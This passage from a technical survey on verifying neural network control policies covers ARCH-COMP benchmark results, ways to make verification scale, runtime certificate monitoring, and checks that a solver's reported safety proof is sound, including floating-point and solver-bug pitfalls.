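| Unicycle (car) | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | not solved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Airplane | 12 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
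| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not solved |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not solved |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not solved | not solved | not solved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not solved | not solved | not solved |

Cruise control and attitude control have polynomial dynamics, of degree 2 and 3, and all three tools solved them within seconds. However, the initial set in the attitude benchmark is only 0.01 wide in each variable.

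The remaining benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a vertical collision avoidance system. It allows the pilot several accelerations after each advisory, but the tools checked only fixed strategies for choosing one. With an initial climb rate of −22.5, the system was safe if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration and unsafe if the pilot always chose the one that brought the aircraft closest to the intruder. With −19.5, it was safe under both strategies, but this result doesn't cover a pilot who mixes them.

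Immrax verified cruise control, the set-trained navigation controller and two TORA properties. It assumes that the controller updates its action continuously, which can change the result. The single pendulum is safe when the controller updates every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found a violation under continuous updates. For attitude control, the report's table lists immrax's result as a violation, but its text describes the benchmark as verified.

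No tool solved the spacecraft docking problem, although its dynamics are linear. The spacecraft's speed may not exceed 0.2 + 0.002054r, where r is its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition. The margin is also thin, since the speed limit at the nearest starting point, where r is about 99, is 0.4033 and the highest starting speed is 0.3960. JuliaReach proved the property after the range of both starting velocities was halved, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198.

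Cart-pole has a long horizon of 500 control steps in ten seconds. CORA verified it in 227 seconds after shrinking the starting range of each state variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original starting volume. JuliaReach had to shrink the quadrotor's starting ranges by a factor of 100 in six variables, so its proof covers a trillionth of the original starting volume.

The verified, falsified and unknown results hardly changed from 2025 to 2026, though JuliaReach became faster and its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. Holzinger and Ladner (2026) confirmed in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* that the results of all four tools were repeatable.

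The navigation and docking controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, and both benchmarks were among the hardest to verify. Many of the other controllers imitate a conventional controller. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, but networks trained by imitation may be easier to verify than policies trained with reinforcement learning.

Some of the largest closed-loop proofs from 2025 and 2026 are:

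| Problem | State variables | Hidden units | Horizon | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, CORA | 12 | 192 | 50 steps | 33 s |
| Aircraft attitude, FABRIC | 6 | 384 | 10 steps | 4,182 s |
| Car, FABRIC | 4 | 1,000 | 50 steps | 794 s |
| Cart-pole, CORA, reduced starting set | 4 | not stated | 500 steps | 227 s |
| Aircraft and obstacle, barrier function | 3 | 128 | unlimited | 25 s |

The last row comes from Vertovec and colleagues, and its 128 units are in the certificate rather than a policy. No row combines many state variables, a large network and a long horizon. Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

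### Smaller policies and easier training

Removing units that never switch on in the region is harmless, because a linear formula can replace them exactly. Ordinary pruning deletes units or weights that seem unimportant, which changes the policy. If someone deletes the second unit of the policy in the running example, the action becomes −2x for every x above −1, even where that exceeds the actuator's limit. The largest next state from [0, 1.3] is then about 1.26, so these states seem to stay inside [−1.3, 1.3], but the original policy leaves that set from x = 1.3. The verification result therefore applies only if the pruned network is the one that runs, and pruning may reduce its reward.

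Pruning can save a lot of time, since the time per region in the experiments of Vertovec and colleagues grew roughly with the number of weights. But it doesn't reduce the number of state variables, which affects the total time more.

Training can also produce networks of the same size that are easier to verify. The formulas −2x and 10x − 12x are equal, but bounding each term separately on [−1, 1] gives a range of ±2 for the first and ±22 for the second. A network with large terms that cancel is hard to bound tightly for the same reason. Ordinary training doesn't penalise such terms, since only the final action affects the reward. Li and colleagues point out that linear bound propagation is differentiable and takes about as long as computing a gradient, so a training program can include the width of the bounds in its loss.

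The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture, one trained on single states and the other with set-based training, which uses a small set of states in place of each single state and updates the weights using the whole set. CORA verified the set-trained controller 181 times faster than the ordinary one, and CROWN-Reach verified it 6 times faster. JuliaReach failed on the ordinary controller but verified the set-trained one in under eight seconds. The benefit therefore isn't specific to one tool's way of computing bounds.

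The drawback is usually lower reward, as in the lane-following experiment of Wu and colleagues. Training for robustness also doesn't guarantee safety. The "more robust" double pendulum controller violates its specification, while the "less robust" one satisfies a different, somewhat looser specification.

### Splitting the work

Splitting the initial set gives tighter bounds on each piece. The pieces can be verified in parallel, and proving the property for all of them proves it for the whole set. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor, 640 for the ordinary navigation controller and only 25 for the set-trained one. But, as with cutting boxes, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables that need splitting. Splitting also doesn't reduce the error from disturbances, which are added again at every step.

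Li and colleagues argue that SMT, mixed-integer and sum-of-squares methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. The kind of set used also seems to matter, since CORA, which uses a different kind from CROWN-Reach, was about 100 times faster on the quadrotor.

For systems made of several parts, one can verify each part separately and treat its neighbours as disturbances. Take two copies of the running example, with states x and y, and let f be the original closed-loop map:

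x′ = f(x) + 0.15y,  y′ = f(y) − 0.15x

If both states are between −c and c, with c at most 1, the next x is at most 0.8c + 0.1c³ + 0.15c. This is at most c exactly when c² ≤ 0.5, so checking each state separately proves that the square with c = 0.707 is invariant. Analyzing the states together can prove that a larger region is invariant. On the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, the next value of x² + y² is at most 0.84, so the whole disc is invariant. The disc has area 3.14, and the square has area 2.

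Separate checks lose these extra states because they allow each neighbour to take its worst value at every moment, but the number of boxes to check grows much more slowly as systems are added. For a chain of ten such systems, cutting each variable's range into ten pieces gives 10¹⁰ boxes for the whole chain. Checking each system with its two neighbours takes at most 1,000 boxes, or 10,000 in total. Separate checks work well when the coupling is weak, but they can fail completely when the systems stay safe only by reacting to each other.

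### Checking certificates while the system runs

A deployed system visits only a tiny part of its state space. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore check a certificate, such as a neural barrier function, only around the current state (*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*). If checking the whole space needs a grid with 100 points along each axis, a system with six state variables needs 10¹² points, while a single run as long as one axis needs only 100 at the same spacing.

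The run isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to check a region that contains every state the system could soon reach. The number of grid points in this region still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the region is a tenth as wide as the whole space in each dimension, six variables need a million points instead of 10¹². The monitor can work without the policy, but it needs a reliable bound on how the system can move in the near future.

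If the monitor observes the state every ε seconds and the fallback controller needs h seconds to make the system safe, each check must cover the next h + 2ε seconds and finish within ε seconds. For a car that observes its state every 0.1 seconds and needs 2 seconds to stop, each check must cover 2.2 seconds and finish in less than 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, if these conditions are met, the monitor gives a warning before the system enters a region where the certificate is invalid. They implemented the method for ReLU barrier functions and report minimal overhead on a satellite rendezvous task.

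This approach provides no proof before deployment. The operator learns only during operation whether the certificate holds along the route, and a warning is useful only if the fallback controller is safe from the state where the warning occurs. Some warnings will also be false, because the region includes states that the system would never have reached.

### Images, contact and many agents

A policy that takes camera images as input may have thousands of pixel values instead of a few state variables. The larger problem is that no polynomial describes which image the camera will produce in a given state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) therefore leaves the images out of the proof. In its aircraft taxiing example, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images. The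 paper assumes the estimate is off by at most a known amount, then computes whether the worst errors within that bound can cause a failure.

In the running example, the policy can likewise receive x + e instead of x, and the interval [−1, 1] stays invariant as long as |e| ≤ 0.5. At x = 1 with e = −0.5, the action is −1 and the next state is exactly 1. The proof doesn't show that a camera's error stays within this bound in fog or at night, so the bound has to come from data.

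Lin and colleagues chose Hamilton-Jacobi reachability because set propagation can be too loose to prove such systems safe. Their method computes, for each state, how close the worst possible run comes to failure. The usual calculation uses a grid over the state space, which limits it to models with few state variables, such as the taxiing model, which has three.

The equations describing a robot that walks or handles objects change whenever a foot or finger makes or breaks contact. A robot with four feet has 16 possible combinations of feet in contact at each time step, which gives about 10⁶⁰ sequences over 50 steps, although most are physically impossible. Bacci and colleagues proved policies for a bouncing ball safe, so verification can handle contact in a very small system. None of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks involves contact, and the largest systems in them have 12 state variables, fewer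 than many walking robots have.

Ten quadrotors with 12 variables each have 120 state variables, before the model includes communication between them. Marzari and colleagues list multi-agent systems among the open challenges. Xiong and Jagannathan handled 896 variables, but only with linear dynamics and linear controllers. Checking each agent separately could extend polynomial methods to many agents that interact weakly. Drones in a tight formation depend on each other's reactions, so a proof that treats each neighbour as a worst-case disturbance would usually fail.

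## Checking that a reported proof is sound

Even when a solver returns unsat, the formula may not describe the system, the deployed policy may compute something slightly different from the policy in the formula, and the solver may be wrong. Most of these errors are easy to test for.

### Contradictory constraints

A proof is vacuous if its assumptions contradict each other, as they did for the pendulum whose Euler step had to satisfy s² + c² = 1. Any query can be tested as in that example, by deleting the safety clause, such as "x′ < −1 or x′ > 1", and checking that the solver returns sat.

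A query can pass this test and still leave out most of the states. Suppose a programmer encodes only the "on" case of each ReLU unit (y = z and z ≥ 0) and forgets the "off" case. On [−1, 1], the second unit of the running policy has the input 2x − 2, which is negative everywhere except at x = 1, so the query covers only that state. It is still unsat with the safety clause and sat without it, just like a correct query. To find the mistake, one can fix x at several values, such as −1, 0 and 0.5, and check that the query without the safety clause is sat each time and gives the same next state as the simulator.

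Many solvers can also return an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that contradict each other. If the core lacks the safety clause, the assumptions are contradictory. In the running example, a core without the policy's equation is just as suspicious, since an arbitrary action could push the state out of [−1, 1]. A core that contains both doesn't rule out these problems, because solvers often include unnecessary constraints.

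### States outside the domain

A formula for the policy or the model may hold only on a limited domain. For example, u = −2x describes the running policy only on [−1, 1]. A solver that uses this formula to check C = [−1.4, 1.4] returns unsat, because the largest next state is 1.3944. But at x = 1.4 the real policy outputs −2, and the next state is 1.4744, which is outside C.

One more solver query can test whether C contains a state outside the domain. The test passes only if the query is unsatisfiable, but here the solver can return x = 1.2. In a bounded check, one can add the states outside the domain to the unsafe set, so that leaving the domain at any step counts as a violation.

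The variable ranges that box-splitting solvers require also restrict which values the solver considers. If the user checks C = [−1.2, 1.2] and declares the same range for x′, the solver can't find a violation, whatever the policy does. Deleting the safety clause doesn't reveal this error, because ordinary steps inside C still satisfy the query. The range of x′ has to include every possible next state. Interval arithmetic gives a safe range, here [−1.6128, 1.6128].

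### Planting a fault

One can catch this error, and many others, by breaking the policy on purpose. Halving the output of the running policy halves both its gain and its action limit:

u = 1 − relu(x + 1) + relu(x − 1)

The action is now −x on [−1, 1] and has magnitude 1 outside it. Before running the solver, the engineer works out the expected answer. For c up to 1, the next state from c is 0.9c + 0.1c³, which is at most c. For c above 1, it is c + 0.1(c³ − 1), which is more than c. The tipping point has therefore moved from 1.26 to exactly 1.

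| Set C | Largest next state, original | Largest next state, faulty | Correct answer for the faulty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.99, 0.99] | 0.8890 | 0.9880 | unsat |
| [−1, 1] | 0.9 | 1 | unsat |
| [−1.01, 1.01] | 0.9130 | 1.0130 | sat |
| [−1.2, 1.2] | 1.1728 | 1.2728 | sat |

A test on [−1, 1] alone would show nothing, because both policies give unsat there, although dReal may return delta-sat for the faulty policy because the margin is zero. On [−1.2, 1.2], the answer must change from unsat to sat when the faulty policy is used, and the solver must return a state more than about 1.1485 from zero, since only those states leave C. If x′ has been mistakenly limited to ±1.2, the answer stays unsat, which makes the error obvious.

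These answers don't show whether the solver received exactly the intended policy. Halving only the gain or only the limit moves the tipping point to 1, as halving both does. Checking one step from each of two states distinguishes these three faults. With both halved, 0.5 leads to 0.4625 and 1.5 leads to 1.7375, and neither of the other faults gives both values.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

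The proof treats the policy as a function over the real numbers, but a computer rounds after nearly every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Such differences can invalidate a verifier's result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked image classifiers with MIPVerify, a verifier that uses the mixed-integer solver Gurobi. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change to it would change the classification. They then took the permitted change that came closest to changing the classification and added tiny random changes to the pixels. In 82 of 320 cases, this produced an image that the network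 misclassified, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such image. The cases covered five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch. A fast algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect how a computer does its arithmetic. One of them classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed both a fault that depends on precision and one that depends on the order of additions, although the second fault never appeared in the eight computing environments they tried.

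These demonstrations used images chosen to lie at the edge of a proof, or networks built to deceive. An ordinary control policy with a comfortable margin is much less exposed to rounding errors. For C = [−1.2, 1.2], the running policy's action can be off by up to 0.272 without a step leaving the set. Even with 16-bit floating-point numbers, the error stays below 0.005, because rounding x changes the action by at most 0.001 and the later roundings add at most 0.004. But for the set [−1.2599, 1.2599], the action can be off by only 0.0001, so a bound of 0.005 would not be enough.

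A margin is a guarantee only if the rounding error of the actual implementation has a proven bound. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly stricter property and hoping the difference covers the error, because a network can amplify rounding errors. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) describes the sounder procedure, which first proves the property over the real numbers and then adds explicit error terms. For the running policy, the query would use u = policy(x) + e with |e| ≤ 0.005.

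To get such a bound, one can evaluate the network with intervals, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues show that the resulting interval contains the deployed network's output if both calculations use the same precision, rounding and order of operations. On a graphics processor, the order may vary between runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough of these details. A few researchers therefore verify the network's C code instead.

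Adding an error term can also reveal that a safety argument works only with perfect arithmetic. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, describe a robot that can only drive towards a wall. It is at distance p and picks a speed v ≥ 0 for the next T seconds, with Tv ≤ p. Over the real numbers, it never hits the wall. But if its actual speed can exceed the chosen one even slightly, the robot can creep forward even when it chooses to stop, and eventually hit the wall. Braking earlier only delays the collision. The robot becomes safe if it can also reverse, because it can then choose a speed that leaves room for the error.

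The cruise control envelope used in the N³V proof had a similar weakness, since it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope and proved a 256-unit network safe with acceleration errors of up to 1.0. The proof took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes without the error term. They then used Daisy, a tool that chooses how many bits each variable needs, to generate fixed-point code for the network with an error of at most 1.0. Fixed-point numbers have a set number of digits after the point, so the size of each rounding error is known in advance.

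A shield also tests the next state in rounded arithmetic, so its result needs the same care. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a program that computes an action in ordinary floating-point arithmetic but accepts it only after a separate check establishes that the exact safety inequality holds.

### Certificates from numerical solvers

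Rounding also affects the certificates that semidefinite solvers such as Mosek return. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017) say in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants* that the results are often unreliable, for reasons that include rounding errors and problems that are badly scaled or have no slack.

Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, gives an example. A program starts with a point (x₁, x₂) within 1.5 of the origin. It repeatedly replaces x₁ with x₁x₂ and then x₂ with minus the new x₁. A numerical solver proposed the invariant that this polynomial never becomes negative:

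1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 0.0000005(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)

Simple arithmetic refutes the reported proof. The run from (1.06, 1.06) goes to (1.1236, −1.1236), then (−1.2625, 1.2625), then (−1.5938, 1.5938), where the polynomial is about −2.4. Roux warns that solvers can return such errors without notice.

The remedy is to check the certificate after the solver has finished. For the running example on [−1, 1], the exact multiplier was 0.81 + 0.17x² + 0.01x⁴. Suppose the solver returns 0.80999 + 0.17001x² + 0.01x⁴ instead. A validator treats these decimals as exact fractions, multiplies by 1 − x² and subtracts the result from 1 − x′². This leaves

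0.19001 − 0.00002x² + 0.00001x⁴

which is positive for every x. The slightly wrong multiplier therefore still gives a correct proof, because the slack of 0.19 absorbs the error.

For larger problems, the validator can use a simple test on the Gram matrix. If the matrix has n rows, each coefficient of the polynomial it produces is wrong by at most ε, and its smallest eigenvalue is at least nε, then a nearby positive semidefinite matrix gives exactly the right polynomial. With three rows and errors of 0.00001, the smallest eigenvalue has to be at least 0.00003. The validator must compute this eigenvalue with guaranteed bounds, or the check has the same weakness as the solver. In *ValidSDP*, Martin-Dorel and Roux (2023) describe exact rational arithmetic as simple but requiring a lot of computation. They use floating-point calculations to produce proofs that the proof assistant Coq can check.

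Validation can fail for a true claim if there is no slack. With the faulty policy from above, [−1, 1] is still invariant, and the identity is

1 − x′² = (1 + 0.19x² + 0.01x⁴)(1 − x²)

with nothing left over. If the solver returns 0.99999 in place of the 1 in the multiplier, the remainder is 0.00001(1 − x²), which is negative outside the interval and so isn't a sum of squares. Monniaux and Corbineau note that numerical methods fail on problems like this, where the set of solutions has no interior. The user can try a slightly smaller set, such as [−0.99, 0.99], or give the candidate to an exact solver.

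### Errors in the solver

Exact solvers don't round, but they are large programs and can contain bugs. The algebra has special cases that are easy to get wrong. For example, the polynomial xy is zero for every y when x = 0, but only at y = 0 for any other x. If NLSAT samples x = 0, it can't use its usual method to extend the result to nearby values of x. Promies and colleagues explain that their method has to detect this case and switch to a different algorithm.

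Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, has exposed wrong answers in Z3 and in CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. A user can do something similar with a single query by rewriting it in ways that can't change the answer. In the running example, the user can replace x with −x or 10z, or reorder the constraints. If one version is unsat and another is sat, the solver or the rewriting has a bug. A time-out on one version doesn't show whether there is a bug.

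It is also worth running a second solver, preferably one with different code and a different method. Agreement between Z3 and cvc5 makes it unlikely that a solver bug produced the result, but both will give the same wrong answer if the query is wrong.

Proofs from mixed-integer solvers are more suspect because these solvers work with rounded numbers and tolerances. Szász and colleagues repeated an earlier attack that uses a network designed to cause numerical errors inside such solvers. Of the eight verifier configurations that returned a result, three missed the fault, and all three use optimisation. Encodings like OVERT's depend on similar solvers, so a proof with a tiny margin deserves a second check.

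The strongest protection is a proof that a small, independent program can check. For linear constraints, this proof is a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into an impossible statement such as 0 > 1. For polynomial constraints, sums of squares can serve the same purpose, and Monniaux and Corbineau note that a formal Coq proof is then fairly easy to obtain. The identity for the region from 1 to 1.2, with its leftover constant of 0.0272, is such a proof.

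An unsat answer from CAD, NLSAT or coverings is harder to check, because the solver tests finitely many samples and the proof must also show that no point between them satisfies the constraints. With one variable, the checker only has to confirm where the polynomials have roots, but with several it also has to check the discriminants and resultants and rely on the theorems that connect them to the cells. A user who needs a checkable proof can therefore use the exact solver to find the invariant and then look for a sum-of-squares identity that confirms it.

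### Following up a sat answer

The engineer first replays the solver's values in the transition model, using exact fractions and the original policy instead of any approximation. If the run is a violation there too, the next step is to replay it in a simulator with the code that will be deployed. The combination of results shows where the fault is:

| Replay in the model | Replay in the simulator | Diagnosis | Example |
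|---|---|---|---|
| safe | not needed | approximation artefact | a straight-line bound on x³ lets 1.25 leave [−1.25, 1.25], but the model gives 1.2453 |
| unsafe | safe | model fault | a model with 3x³ in place of x³ sends 1 to 1.1, but the simulator gives about 0.89 |
| unsafe | unsafe | policy fault | the faulty policy sends 1.2 to 1.2728, and the simulator also leaves [−1.2, 1.2] |

To remove an artefact, the engineer needs tighter bounds or a smaller delta. To fix a model fault, the engineer has to replace the model or correct its error bound, and then repeat any earlier proofs that used the old model or bound. For a policy fault, the open-action query described in the section on solver queries shows whether retraining can help.

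The simulator must not be a copy of the transition model. If both use the same Euler step, their results will always match, so the engineer can't discover a fault in the model. If the query contains a disturbance, the replay has to use the solver's disturbance value at every step, and the engineer should ask whether that sequence of values could occur in practice.

If the violation is a counterexample to induction, a diagnosed policy fault applies to the set C and not yet to the system. For policies with memory, Marzari and colleagues point out that a verifier may pick an internal memory state that no real history could have produced. The replay should therefore begin with a real sequence of observations that leads to that memory state.

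### What to put in the report

Marzari and colleagues list it as an open question whether a guarantee should cover the policy, the closed loop or a whole set of environments. A verification report should at least make clear which of these it covers. For the running example, it could contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | x′ = x + 0.1(x³ + u), an Euler step of length 0.1 |
| Error bound | a disturbance of at most 0.09, of which 0.045 covers the Euler error |
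| Domain | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| Property | no run that starts in [−1, 1] has a sampled state outside it |
| Horizon | unlimited, by an inductive invariant |
| Solver | name, version, options and the complete query file |
| Tolerance | none for an exact solver; the value of delta for dReal |
| Policy | a hash of the weight file, the number format and the code that evaluates the network |

The hash is a short fingerprint of the policy file that changes whenever the file does. If an engineer retrains the policy or compresses its weights, anyone can compare hashes and see that the report describes a different policy.
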